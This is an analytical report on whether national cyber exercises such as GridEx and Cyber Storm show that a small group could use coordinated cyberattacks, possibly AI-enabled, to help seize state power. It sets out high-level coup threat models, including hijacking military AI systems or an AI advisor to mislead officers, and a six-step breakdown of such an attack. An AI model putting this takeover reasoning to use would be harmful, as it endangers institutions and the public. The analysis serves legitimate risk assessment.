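# National cyber exercises as evidence about simultaneous infrastructure attack

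## The exercises and the claim they are used to test

In national cyber exercises, governments, utilities, banks and telecommunications companies practise responding to a large cyberattack. The organisers mostly want better plans, and better contacts between people who would have to work together in a crisis. The results also bear on the claim that a small group could use cyber operations to disable enough of a country's institutions, at a moment it chose and for long enough, to help it take control of the state. This report uses "seizure-day attack" to mean a coordinated cyberattack on many institutions, timed for the hours or days in which a group tries to take power.

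### Where the claim comes from

The claim comes from recent work on coups and artificial intelligence. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar treat hacking as one of several routes to power. They worry most about plots by insiders (leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials) with AI that outperforms the best human experts at hacking and strategy.

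They describe four ways cyber operations could contribute to a coup. A group might hack many autonomous weapons at once, disabling some and taking control of the rest. (In April 2025, they thought military systems were not yet autonomous or widespread enough for this.) It might break into military communication channels and make the coup seem certain to succeed. It might take over an AI system that officers rely on for advice, and have it tell all of them that the coup already has the army's support. Or a head of state might secretly attack the country's own infrastructure, blame a foreign power and invoke emergency powers.

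None of these is quite an attack on electricity, telecommunications, finance and public services together on the day power is seized. The attack on infrastructure comes closest, but it serves as a pretext, which it could do even if electricity were restored by the next morning. The broader claim extends the argument from military systems to civil ones, but only part of the reasoning carries over. Forethought gives two reasons to think one attacker could hack enough systems at once. The first, that a few people with exclusive access to superior AI could find many flaws in many systems, applies to banks as well as drones. The second is that most military AI systems might share the same flaws because AI from a single developer had designed them. That would be a common-mode failure, in which many systems fail at once because they share a component, supplier or flaw. Utilities and ministries have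 bought their equipment from many suppliers over decades, so the second reason applies to them only where they use the same product.

Other writers have repeated the idea but added little to its cyber side. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* lists hacking many military AI systems as one way to stage an automated coup. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to an unreleased model, and includes cyber operations in the skills that would make such a model useful for seizing power.

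### Six steps

For a seizure-day attack to work, the group has to:

1. gain access to many targets;
2. keep that access unnoticed until the chosen day;
3. trigger the effects together;
4. turn intrusion into loss of service;
5. spread the loss to other systems, or sustain it against repair;
6. stop institutions from deciding and communicating.

The probability of each step is conditional on the steps before it. For example, the relevant chance of triggering effects at fifty substations in the same hour is the chance given that the group is already inside all fifty undetected. This affects how to interpret exercises, because most of them begin partway down the list. Planners assume that the attackers got in, stayed hidden and struck, and the players rehearse what follows.

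Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break attacks down in a similar way, and in their models an attack succeeds only if every step does. They also point out that one success can make another more likely, because attackers who have found one way of moving through a network can use it again. Similarly, success against one target ought to help much more against others that share a product than against those that do not. Two of their nine scenarios involve sabotage of infrastructure, but each concerns a single facility, so neither covers simultaneous attacks on many sites.

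GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* analyses an attack causing $100 billion in damage, which would take a blackout of about 100 million people for roughly a week. It considers two methods, wrecking critical equipment or setting off a spreading blackout and sustaining it, and finds no single technical bottleneck in either. It finds that attackers are limited by their operational capacity to combine many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI programs could coordinate assaults on several targets simultaneously. If so, AI would ease that constraint, but they present this as a possibility, not something observed.

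Johns Hopkins APL (2025), an American applied-physics laboratory, argues that solar panels, batteries and other small power sources spread across the country multiply the targets an adversary must disrupt to cause a blackout. It also notes that aggregators, companies that gather and control the power from many small devices, are growing. An attacker who got inside a large aggregator would reach thousands of devices through that single breach, so the gain from dispersal depends on how the devices are controlled.

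GovAI puts its scenario four orders of magnitude above any grid cyberattack on record, and a rough calculation gives a similar ratio. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how a Russian military unit hacked the Ukrainian grid in 2015 and left over 200,000 people without power for several hours. If "several" means five, that is about a million person-hours without power, compared with nearly 17 billion for 100 million people over a week. But $100 billion is a threshold for economic damage, and a group trying to seize power may need to cause much less. A one-day blackout of a capital region with five million inhabitants would come to 120 million person-hours, which is still far beyond the record, at a little over a hundred times the Ukrainian attack.

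GovAI thinks that the most capable states may already be able to mount the $100 billion attack, and that fear of retaliation or escalation restrains them outside open conflict. A head of state or general who used that capability against their own country would have less reason to fear a foreign response, and might have legitimate access to some of the targets from the start. Steps one to three are easier for such a leader than for a group of outsiders.

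Breaking into a system does not by itself cut off a service. Cyberattacks have a reputation for small, temporary effects, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) attributes this partly to human operators, who act as a non-digital barrier between an attacker and the physical effect and help restore service afterwards. The same paper warns that this protection may shrink as AI components take over work in critical systems. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), former US defence secretary Leon Panetta raises the possibility that attackers would turn off the lights and also disable the backup systems. Preventing recovery in this way is step five, and it would turn a nuisance of a few hours into something a plotter could use.

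The sixth step is the least technical. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose book *Seizing Power* argues that a military coup succeeds by making everyone in the armed forces expect it to succeed. Plotters capture a radio station, announce that they have won, and take a few important buildings to make the announcement credible. When nobody contradicts them, even soldiers who dislike the new rulers obey, because each assumes that the others already do. Forethought cites successful coups by 60 troops in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981, and lists confusion about what was happening among the reasons other units didn't intervene.

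On this account, an attack on the day plotters seize power would help them mainly by silencing people who would otherwise object, and a few hours might be enough. It could also hurt them, because a blackout would block their own proclamation as well as the government's messages unless they kept a channel for themselves, and it may give soldiers and officials an obvious reason to stay at their posts. Institutions can also prepare. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* predicts that an attack on several sectors would degrade digital communications and expose a gap in federal command. It recommends a physical operations centre where agencies can meet in person, which would make officials less dependent on the network.

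### Who decides whether the attack succeeds

Exercises differ in many ways, but for judging the seizure-day claim the most useful difference is who, or what, determines that the attack works.

| Kind of exercise | What participants do | What decides whether the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Officials and executives say what they would do as a scenario unfolds | The planners, before the day |
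| Functional exercise | Staff carry out their response procedures against simulated events, without touching live systems | The planners, who may adjust the script during play |
| Live-fire exercise | A red team attacks and blue teams defend working computers on a cyber range, an isolated network built to imitate real systems | The skill of the teams, on a network the planners designed |
| Red-team test | Authorised attackers try to break into an organisation's working network | The real defences, up to the point where the rules tell the attackers to stop |
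| Equipment trial | Engineers operate real hardware, for example to restart a dead section of grid | Usually nobody: the trial starts from the damage, and the equipment decides how recovery goes |
| War game | Players take the parts of attackers, governments or companies | Umpires, a set of rules or a script |

Tabletop and functional exercises have long-established definitions. Grance, Nolan and colleagues wrote them for the US standards agency NIST in *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities*, and *What is a cyber exercise*, from the Finnish university of applied sciences JAMK, gives the same ones. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator presents a scenario and asks questions about roles and decisions, and no one deploys equipment. In a functional exercise, people perform their actual duties. Both kinds use injects, which are pieces of scripted news or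 scripted events that players receive and must respond to. The *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, tells organisers not to show players the document that sets out the injects. This is sensible for training, but it also means that nothing the players do before the first inject can stop the attack.

War games vary more than other types of exercise. The consequences of players' moves may be written beforehand or decided during play, according to *Exercise Descriptions* from FEMA, the US emergency management agency. A reader has to find out which method a game used before treating its result as evidence.

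Organisers' labels can also mislead. Under FEMA's definition, a full-scale exercise may send people and resources to the scene to act as if the incident were real. HSToday's *CISA's Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises* calls Cyber Storm, the US national exercise, "full-scale" but says that play never touches live systems. By the definitions in the table, Cyber Storm is a functional exercise, as is most of GridEx, the North American grid industry's equivalent.

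Each kind of exercise can provide evidence about only some of the six steps. Red-team tests are useful for studying access and concealment because the defences and the people monitoring them are real. Live-fire exercises such as NATO's Locked Shields can cover the steps up to and including loss of service, but on imitation systems. Equipment trials show how quickly engineers can restore lost service. Tabletop exercises, functional exercises and war games are better suited to the sixth step because participants actually have to make decisions and communicate. Simultaneous effects on many working institutions are the hardest to test because no operator would let a red team attempt them.

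### Scripted and measured outcomes

A scripted outcome is a result that planners wrote into the scenario, such as an outage or its length. A measured outcome is a recorded result that depended on what players, attackers or equipment did. One exercise normally produces both, and they may appear in the same sentence of its after-action report, which is the organisers' account of what the exercise showed and what should change.

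In an invented example, staff at a utility receive an inject, a scripted message saying that malicious software has shut down a substation, 40,000 customers have no power, and repairs will take eight hours. The staff look for the right contact at the regional telephone company, whose exchange depends on that substation, and reach it after 50 minutes. The after-action report records that "a cyberattack caused an eight-hour outage, and the utility alerted the telephone company within 50 minutes". A planner made up the eight hours, and would have written eighty to put more strain on the staff. The 50 minutes was measured, but only for one team on one occasion, when everyone knew it was an exercise.

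If the exercise instead took place on a cyber range, a red team might try to shut down ten copies of the substation's control system and succeed with three. That would be a measured outcome for step four, although it would depend on how faithfully the copies imitate the original and on which weaknesses the planners left in them. Alternatively, the utility might switch off the real substation one night and find that its crews take three hours to restore it by hand. That would measure recovery, but not whether an attacker could have caused the outage.

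Some results depend on both the planners and the players. Suppose the planners had written a rule that the outage would end at two in the afternoon if crews set out within an hour, and at six if they did not. The players' actions would then affect the length of the outage, but only by determining which of the planners' two end times applied.

Figures from scripted scenarios can be cited far outside their original context. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) cites a scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's in which attackers needed to take down only 10 percent of the generators they targeted to cause a widespread blackout. That figure is part of the scenario, not an observed success rate, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely attackers are to take down that many generators.

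### How a grid fails and restarts

Electricity is the service that most of the others lean on, and a few facts about grids are needed to follow the exercises.

Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second. Operators in control centres keep them matched using telemetry, the stream of data from substations and power stations that shows voltages, power flows and which switches are open. When telemetry is lost, operators can see only part of what is happening on the grid, so they have to telephone power stations and send crews out to read instruments and work switches by hand. The loss does not by itself cut off anyone's power, but it makes a second fault more dangerous.

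When a large power station goes offline, the frequency of the whole grid begins to fall. Operators or automatic relays may then shed load, deliberately disconnecting some customers to keep the rest supplied. Part of an outage caused by an attack may therefore be a defensive measure. If load shedding comes too late or is insufficient, protective devices disconnect more lines and generators to prevent damage. The remaining lines then become overloaded and disconnect too. This is a cascading failure, in which a failure in one system causes failures in others that depend on it.

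After a total shutdown the grid needs a blackstart, a restart without outside electricity. Most large power stations cannot do this alone, because their pumps, fans and controls need power before the station can produce any. A few can, typically hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with their own batteries or diesel engines. Engineers start these first, use them to power a line to the next station, and reconnect customers in small blocks so that supply and demand stay matched. They then join the separately restored areas.

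Two dependencies can slow the restart. Gas-fired stations need pressure in the pipelines, and some of the compressors that maintain it run on electricity. Control centres and field crews need telephone and data links, which rely on exchanges and mobile masts that also need power. During an outage, these run on batteries, which usually last for hours, or on generators, which last as long as someone can bring fuel. If the restart takes longer than those reserves last, the crews lose the links they need to finish it.

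## GridEx and rehearsed attacks on the North American grid

GridEx is North America's largest exercise in responding to attacks on the electricity grid. NERC, the body that sets and enforces reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, holds it every two years through its Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which shares threat warnings among utilities. Most players come from electricity companies, and some come from gas and telecommunications firms and government agencies.

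The exercise has two parts. During two days of distributed play, staff stay at their workplaces and receive injects in sequence. They look up the simulated grid's state in the exercise software, practise sharing information inside and outside the company, and work through their internal procedures. A control cell near Washington manages the play and gathers lessons, according to the SANS Institute, a security-training organisation. On the third day, in the executive tabletop, industry executives and government leaders discuss what they would do in a very large emergency.

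Thousands of people take part in distributed play, but they don't all face the same attack. ASIS International's *Mass Emergency Planning Exercise Tests Resilience to Coordinated Converged Attacks* (2024) explains that the E-ISAC's team writes the common materials and local planners use them to design their own exercises. For the 2025 edition, small utilities could use a reduced version called "GridEx-in-a-Box", with one short cyber scenario and one short physical one. MRO, a regional reliability organisation, told them to pick only the ready-made injects relevant to their systems. Utilities with even less time could work through slides with notes for a facilitator.

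This is a sensible way to train a rural cooperative and a company with millions of customers in the same week, but it means nobody can add up the results. One planner may choose an inject because it exposes a weakness the company already suspects, while another may drop the same inject because it would disrupt the exercise. A count of the utilities that "survived" GridEx would therefore partly reflect how hard their own planners had made it.

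Some utilities use simulators as well as scripted messages. Gate 15 (2026) reports that Jesse Sythe, who now manages the GridEx programme, coordinated five earlier editions at a Connecticut control centre of the utility Eversource and developed scenarios there for a full-fidelity simulator. A grid simulator calculates how voltages and power flows respond to each operator action, so operators who shed load too late can cause a simulated blackout. The size of that blackout would be a measured outcome, even though a planner chose the initial damage. Such results would be useful from many utilities at once, but the organisers of GridEx VII could not observe play inside the participating organisations.

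### GridEx VII and the links between control centres

GridEx VII took place in November 2023. Distributed play ran on the 14th and 15th, and the tabletop followed on the 16th, in Washington and online. Daily Energy Insider describes a scenario in which participants had to recover from coordinated and prolonged cyber and physical attacks.

GridEx VII's most relevant finding for a seizure-day attack was a possible common-mode weakness in the telemetry links between control centres. Each centre gets data directly from its own territory but depends on neighbouring centres to know what is happening beyond it. If many centres exchange data in the same way, a single flaw could cut them all off from each other at once.

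That would make the first and third of the six steps much easier, because the attackers would need one way in that worked everywhere instead of the dozens they might otherwise need. But the finding is about a possible weakness. Nobody attacked the links to test whether one flaw would disable them all or how quickly engineers could restore them.

Losing the links wouldn't immediately cut anyone's power either. Operators would telephone their neighbours and probably run the grid more cautiously, with more power in reserve. To cause a blackout, the attackers would need something else to go wrong while the operators could see only part of the grid. They could wait for an ordinary fault, but a group that had to act on a particular day would need to cause the second failure itself.

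### What players expected to slow a restart

Participants in GridEx VI in 2021 agreed that losing communications would essentially halt restoration. This is plausible, because at each step of a blackstart the control centre has to instruct a power station or substation and confirm that crews are clear of the line. If they can't speak to each other, a mistake could injure someone or bring down the part of the grid just restored.

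This is better evidence than the scripted outages, because the participants were describing their own procedures, which they knew independently of the planners' script. But it is still a judgement made in a discussion, and it doesn't establish how many channels would have to fail before work stopped, or how much a crew could do under instructions agreed in advance.

Utilities plan for such failures by ranking their channels as primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. One objective of GridEx VIII, in November 2025, was to document the current state of communications technology and find where those arrangements needed strengthening. So four years after players had called communications indispensable, the organisers were still establishing what the industry had. According to ThreatBeat's summary, the report on GridEx VIII recommends better communication in a large emergency between the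 reliability coordinators, who oversee the grid across whole regions, and the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, through which utility executives deal with the federal government.

Because utilities depend on communications, attackers who disabled telephone and data networks along with the grid could make a blackout last much longer than if they attacked the grid alone. But they would also have to succeed in a second industry, against different engineers and equipment, and disable whatever backup channels the utilities had kept. The attack on communications would prolong the blackout only until communications were restored.

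Three other problems recur across the editions:

- **Gas supply.** Because some pipeline compressors run on electricity, grid operators have to know which ones to reconnect early, and the gas companies have to be reachable to tell them.
- **Spare equipment.** Crews can close an opened switch in minutes if nothing is broken. A wrecked high-voltage transformer is a different matter, because manufacturers build large ones to order and a utility may have no suitable spare. An attack that only switches things off is much easier to undo than one that destroys them.
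- **Conflicting priorities.** A grid operator restarting from nothing wants to send the first power to the next power station. Hospitals, military bases, telephone exchanges and gas compressors all have a claim to it as well, and someone has to decide between them.

The last of these is partly a question of who is in charge. Under a 2015 law, the US president can declare a grid security emergency, and the energy secretary can then order utilities to take specific measures. No president had used this authority before GridEx VI, so the executives and officials had no real case to draw on. The law's design matters for a seizure of power because the secretary can't issue these orders until the president declares an emergency. In Forethought's scenario of a head of state who secretly attacks the country's own infrastructure, the attacker would also hold the emergency authority over the grid. If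 outsiders cut off or detained the president, utilities might wait for orders that nobody could give, although grid operators can shed load and begin a restart without a declaration.

### Who caused the blackouts

The outages in GridEx are large and long because planners chose to make them so. Tabletop scripts skip ahead to "two weeks and beyond" or "one month later" so that executives have to discuss fuel, spare parts and exhausted staff.

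Scripts can favour the defenders too. In the scenario for GridEx V, in 2019, operators averted a wider blackout. The planners wrote that outcome because they needed a grid that was badly damaged but still worth discussing. Like the scripted month-long outages, it is poor evidence of whether operators would contain a real attack.

Much of the damage in the scenarios also came from gunfire and explosives. This is realistic for training, since a hostile state could combine physical and cyber attacks and a utility has to cope with whatever happens. But it means the resulting outages can't be credited to cyber means alone. Physical attackers don't need to turn an intrusion into a physical effect (step four) before they can destroy the equipment that takes longest to replace. They do have to be on site, so a group that adds gunmen at a number of substations needs more people, who must travel, carry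 weapons and keep the plan secret. The group then loses much of what makes a cyber plot attractive to a small group.

GridEx VIII simulated a coordinated attack by a hostile state and added drones to the scenario. Its distributed play ran on 18 and 19 November 2025 and the tabletop exercise on the 20th, according to the American Public Power Association. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) lists a sporting event, drones and military threats among the elements of the exercise. Unmanned Airspace's *NERC* reports that, in the tabletop, several drones struck a nuclear generating station and a transformer station and caused "extensive load shed".

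SkySafe, which sells drone detection, has already treated that load shedding as a finding. Its *Modernize Energy Grid Security with These 5 Takeaways from GridEx VIII* (2026) concludes that the exercise "showed that drones can be used to coordinate attacks" on critical infrastructure. The exercise did not show this, because no drone flew at a real switchyard and the loss of supply was part of the scenario. Drones may well be able to do this, but the evidence has to come from actual attacks or from tests on equipment.

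The participants' comments on the law are much more useful. Participants reported that government agencies give differing guidance on which detection technologies utilities may use. NERC's Kimberly Mielcarek told Utility Dive that US aviation rules treat drones like any other aircraft, so utilities are reluctant to interfere with one in flight and can deal with it only once it is on the ground, "which is often too late". This restriction applies however likely the scenario is, and the discussion brought it to the attention of people who could change it. Some of the law has changed since the exercise. Charlie O'Connell of Fortem Technologies, another drone-defence company, told Utility Dive that a defence act signed in December 2025 expanded the powers of state and local police to detect and stop drones that pose a credible threat.

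### How much the organisers could see

The best figures on what participants did come from a survey after GridEx VII, which 82 of the 252 participating organisations answered, or about a third. The median respondent had coordinated with two outside partners during the exercise, and 7 percent, or about six organisations, had coordinated with water utilities.

These are measured outcomes only in a loose sense, because participants reported their own actions. The organisations that replied may also have been the more active ones, in which case the typical participant coordinated with fewer than two partners. Even if the survey is accurate, two contacts are a very small sample of the connections a utility would need in an emergency that hit electricity, gas, telephones and water together. GridEx VII therefore provides little evidence about whether failures would spread between those sectors,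 or whether the companies could stop them. Low coordination in an exercise also doesn't mean low coordination in a crisis. A local planner may have left the water company out of that year's script, but a utility that really lost its cooling water would contact others for help.

More than 370 organisations joined the next edition, GridEx VIII, 48 percent more than in 2023, and SkySafe puts the number of individual participants at over 28,000. SecurityWeek attributes the growth partly to new, easier ways to take part, and reports a 70 percent rise among small and medium-sized utilities. Higher attendance is good for preparedness, because small utilities have fewer specialists and probably gain most from the practice. It adds less to the evidence about a simultaneous attack, because an organisation that spent an afternoon on selected injects counts the same as one that staffed a control room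 for two days.

The organisers built GridEx this way because they intend it as training. Staff learn more from problems that fit their own equipment than from a uniform test, and a company is more likely to try something difficult, and to admit that it went badly, if its regulator isn't watching. Executives can discuss a month without power only if the exercise starts from the assumption that the power is off. An exercise designed to estimate an attacker's chances would need a common scenario, observers in every control room and some way for the defenders to prevent the attack. It would also cost far more and would probably teach a small utility less.

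## Cyber Storm and other national response exercises

GridEx covers other industries mainly where the grid depends on them. Cyber Storm, the US government's national cyber exercise, puts many industries, federal agencies and states into one simulated emergency, in which each has information the others need. It provides weak evidence about whether an attack would work, but it is one of the few chances to see how government and companies would try to work out what was happening during one.

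### How Cyber Storm works

The Department of Homeland Security held the first Cyber Storm in February 2006, and its agency CISA now runs the series. Players take part from their own desks. For three days, a control cell sends them injects, which are messages describing simulated problems on their employer's network, while the real networks are unaffected. Players respond as they would on a working day by investigating, calling in the lawyers and the press office, and deciding whom to tell outside the organisation. A simulated news and social media site shows complaints from angry customers.

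Cyber Storm exercises take far longer to prepare than to run. Preparing for Cyber Storm IX, held in April 2024, took about 18 months and five large planning meetings, and about 250 people attended the meeting on the master list of injects, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024). CISA's *Cyber Storm 2020 After-Action Report* (2020) explains that organisations in that year's exercise picked from eight ready-made storylines and adapted them to their own systems. A player's own colleague may therefore have tailored the attack so that it would succeed.

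The last three scripts with published reports all rely on a common-mode weakness. In 2020 the planners assumed flaws in the basic services that direct internet traffic and confirm that a website is genuine. In 2022, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII* (2022), the imaginary attackers used a previously unknown way into shared services to attack both office networks and industrial control systems. In 2024 they had a tool for getting into badly configured cloud accounts.

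A shared flaw lets planners simulate attacks on a hundred companies at the same time. But because the planners supply the flaw, Cyber Storm can't test whether a real group could find one and exploit it against that many victims before anyone noticed.

### Cyber Storm IX

More than 2,200 people from over 200 organisations took part in Cyber Storm IX. Participants included 35 federal departments and agencies, 11 partner countries and more than 100 companies from 12 critical infrastructure sectors. CISA also counts 13 states, but three of those only observed and three only attended seminars, so seven played.

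The number of sectors can also mislead. CISA built the scenario around food and agriculture, and 30 private organisations from that sector took part. The participant list also names about 20 financial institutions, but only four energy companies and two communications companies. The exercise "spanning 12 sectors" therefore did not rehearse 12 sectors failing together, and it adds little to the evidence from GridEx on electricity and telephones failing at once.

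The script included a cascading failure. HSToday describes how the simulated attackers got into the networks of food companies, slowed deliveries from factories to shops, and caused payment outages at grocery retailers, while media reports of delays and errors added to public confusion. These outcomes were scripted, and nobody established that a real intrusion at a food manufacturer would stop a supermarket from taking cards.

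The measured outcomes describe how participants responded. CISA gathered them from observers' notes, questionnaires and debriefings, and reports them mostly in words such as "some" and "many" rather than as counts or times. Of its eight findings, one concerns cloud security, one concerns organisations' internal response plans, and six concern communication between organisations: sharing threat information, reporting incidents to the government, coordinating federal agencies, working with other countries, using the information networks that serve particular industries and regions, and knowing the right person to call.

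#### Inside the organisations

Staff from the cloud companies sat in a simulation cell, ready to help customers investigate, but received far fewer inquiries than they had expected. CISA suggests that many customers had built up their own ability to respond, but it acknowledges that some organisations had not discovered the cloud incident by the time play ended.

This is weak evidence that attackers could stay hidden, the second step, for three days, which would be ample time to seize power. The players could find only the clues the planners gave them, at the pace the planners chose. An organisation that discovered nothing may have had poor investigators, or its local planner may have released the decisive clue too late.

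Other problems are harder to attribute to the script. When their main means of communication went out of action, some organisations found that they had no backup on record, a gap that planners could not have invented. Most participants had never looked closely at their contracts with cloud providers, and several learned only during the exercise that they didn't know how long it might take to recover a locked account or what documents they would need to prove ownership. Organisations also struggled when the one person who understood a system or could take decisions was missing.

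These weaknesses would help an attacker, because repairs take longer when the victims have to work out whom to call. CISA doesn't report how much longer, so the finding can't be used to estimate how long an outage would last. The weaknesses are among the easier ones to fix, since a company can print a contact list and choose a backup messaging service in a week.

#### Reporting to the government

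A company or state that suffers a cyberattack may have to send similar reports to several federal agencies through different systems. CISA gives the example of a state whose tax, health and transport departments are all attacked. The state might have to report to the Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Transportation.

Those who did report during the exercise heard nothing back, and said this would discourage them from reporting again. Federal officials were also slow to share information. Players from industry and the states complained that these officials withheld sensitive material even from people with security clearances. Participants, including some from the intelligence agencies, agreed that officials spent too long debating how to label information, much of which was already public or had come from companies.

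Participants wanted a single place to report, run by CISA. That would make sense in a foreign attack, when every agency wants the same facts quickly. It looks less attractive if people inside the government are behind the attack, as in Forethought's scenario in which a head of state attacks the country's own infrastructure. The attackers would need to control or mislead only one office, whereas duplicate reports leave copies with several agencies and often with an industry body.

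#### Deciding who is in charge

Under a 2016 presidential directive, CISA leads the effort to help victims of a major cyberattack, the FBI leads the investigation, and an office under the director of national intelligence leads intelligence work. If an incident is large enough, officials can set up a temporary Cyber Unified Coordination Group to coordinate their work. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, published later in 2016, describes how these arrangements should work.

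Cyber Storm IX took federal officials most of the way through that process. CISA and other agencies scored the simulated incident "High", or orange. CISA then briefed the Cyber Response Group, which the National Security Council convenes at the White House. That group thought an incident of this size should be rated "Severe", or red, and recommended setting up the coordination group. Time ran out before players could see the coordination group fully at work, and people from both government and industry said they didn't know what it would do.

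The dispute over the colour matters little, since officials moved on to the next step anyway. It is more worrying that some important agencies gave no opinion on the score because they couldn't spare the staff. Limited resources also reduced the FBI's part in the exercise. An agency may reasonably put real work ahead of a simulation, and would presumably find the staff in a real emergency. But CISA itself worried that other crises could also leave agencies short of staff, and an attack that coincided with an attempted seizure of power would certainly compete with other crises.

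In Cyber Storm VIII, two years earlier, the government did form the coordination group, and its members held several daily conference calls. The unfinished process in 2024 therefore doesn't show that the government can't form the group. During the earlier exercise, seven agencies from five countries also wrote a joint technical warning, a first for the series. A month later, US agencies issued a real joint warning about attackers who could gain control of industrial systems.

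The coordination group organises technical help and intelligence, so if it meets a day late during a coup, repairs may start late. But a governor, a general or a chief justice can deny that the plotters have won without waiting for an agreed incident score, provided that someone will broadcast the denial. Cyber Storm tests the procedures for responding to a cyberattack, and most of the people who would have to resist a takeover have no part in those procedures.

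#### Other countries and personal contacts

The partner countries dealt with simulated attacks on their own food, finance and transport companies. They exchanged enough information to know that others were under attack too, but not enough to understand the whole campaign. Much of what a government learns from its companies is too sensitive to share, and several offices within CISA deal with foreign partners, but none is clearly the first to contact.

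Players did better where they already knew someone. States preferred to work with staff they had met at CISA's regional offices, and companies that knew people at their cloud provider got help more easily. An attacker can't easily destroy these relationships, so they could help a government whose formal channels have failed, but only if people can still reach each other. Real telephones and email worked throughout Cyber Storm, and some of the confusion in the 2024 exercise would probably have been worse without them.

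### Problems since 2006

Several of these problems date back to the first exercise. The department's report on Cyber Storm I found that responders dealt fairly well with single attacks but treated most incidents as separate events, and had trouble seeing how incidents in different industries were connected. In 2020, CISA again found that recognising a coordinated campaign depends on many organisations sharing what they see, and that its own ability to connect incidents depends on those organisations reporting them. In 2024, the partner countries knew of each other's incidents but couldn't fully understand the campaign behind them.

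This is the coordination problem most relevant to a seizure-day attack, because a group that strikes many institutions at once gains time if each one thinks it is the only victim. The advantage may not last long once the damage is visible. A bank whose systems fail quietly may not know that a ministry has the same trouble, but people would notice the power, telephones and cash machines all failing on the same morning, even without an information-sharing centre. Slow recognition helps an attacker most while the intrusions are still hidden, when a warning from one victim could lead the others to check their own systems.

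Uncertainty about national plans has lasted just as long. The lessons of 2006 included roles and responsibilities, and coordination between agencies. In 2020, players suggested improvements to how officials score incidents, and in 2024 officials asked for the scoring to be clarified. After the 2022 exercise, CISA reported that national plans had "limited impact or influence on private sector response" and recommended revising them. Two years later, when it published its account of the 2024 exercise, the response plan still dated from 2016 and a new draft was about to go out for comment.

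Companies ignored the plan, but that isn't necessarily a serious problem. A utility or bank mostly restores its own systems with its own staff and contractors, and can do so without consulting a federal plan. The plan matters more when victims compete for the same help or someone has to decide which service to restore first.

Incident reporting rules have moved at a similar pace. Congress passed a law in March 2022 that will require critical infrastructure companies to report serious incidents to CISA, and the agency published a proposed rule in April 2024, the month of Cyber Storm IX. It left the new duties out of the exercise because they weren't yet in force. They were still not in force in May 2026, when Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reported that CISA had scheduled four more public meetings on the proposal in mid-June, replacing earlier ones that a shutdown of the department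 had prevented.

In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published *DHS Needs to Fully Address Lessons Learned from Its First Cyber Storm Exercise*. The Department of Homeland Security had drawn eight lessons from the exercise and listed 66 activities to address them. It had completed most of these, but 16 were still under way with no completion dates, and 7 were only planned. GAO warned that later exercises might repeat the lessons of the first.

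This kind of completion rate somewhat overstates the department's progress, because many of the activities were things like meeting with foreign and industry officials or refining procedures. A meeting can be marked complete the day it takes place, but it is much harder to check whether it will help a telephone company learn sooner of an attack on a bank. GAO counted activities and did not measure such improvements.

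### Why the same findings return

This repetition may reveal a lasting weakness, or the organisers may keep finding what they set out to look for. The second explanation has some support. The exercises in 2020, 2022 and 2024 had nearly the same objectives, which were to examine national plans and to assess or improve information sharing. CISA's *Cyber Storm* web page also lists coordination between agencies among the things participants practise. An exercise with those objectives will produce findings about plans and information sharing whatever happens.

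Participants also help to steer the exercise. CISA (2022) promised in a planning flyer that Cyber Storm IX would draw on past participants' suggestions about what to include. People who found reporting to the government frustrating last time may well ask to practise it again. CISA also had a stake in one of the findings. It wanted the exercise to compare centralised and dispersed reporting, and then reported that participants preferred a central system led by CISA. They may be right, but the finding would be more convincing if a source other than CISA confirmed it.

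New players also make repeated findings more likely. Water companies joined for the first time in 2022, and many food companies in 2024, and people who have never handled a national cyber emergency will find the national plan unfamiliar. The same findings can therefore recur even if earlier players learned from the exercises. New players can't fully explain the repetition, though, because the 2022 exercise also attracted a record number of organisations that had played before.

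Evidence from outside the scripted exercises supports some of the findings. The duplicated reporting channels also exist in day-to-day operations, as the Department of Homeland Security described in a 2023 report. In the same year, GAO asked 14 federal agencies and 7 other organisations about sharing information on cyber threats, and 13 of the 21 said that limits on sharing classified or sensitive material were a problem. The exercises also find successes, such as the coordination group that worked in 2022.

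So the weaknesses in reporting and in sharing sensitive information are probably real and lasting. It is less clear that the same people have remained unaware of national plans, or that coordination has failed to improve. To find out, CISA would have to give similar organisations a similar problem every two years and measure the same thing each time, such as the hours between one company's first report and a useful warning reaching the others. Without such a measure, a report calling for better information sharing could come from a government that had become twice as fast since 2006 or from one that had not improved at all.

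### Cyber Storm X and National Level Exercise 2026

CISA announced Cyber Storm X for fall 2026, with about 2,000 participants, up from 500 in 2006. By early December there was no public account of the exercise taking place, but that doesn't mean CISA cancelled it. The agency took about five months to publish its findings after each of the last two exercises, so a report would probably not appear until 2027 even if this one was held on time. The announcement, the only public source so far, mentions geopolitical threats and risks from AI but gives no scenario.

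DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*, reported in November on guidance for CISA staff on what senior officials need to know about major risks, national preparedness and the agency's own ability to respond. The guidance at least addresses the gap that Cyber Storm IX exposed between the people collecting information and those deciding how to act on it.

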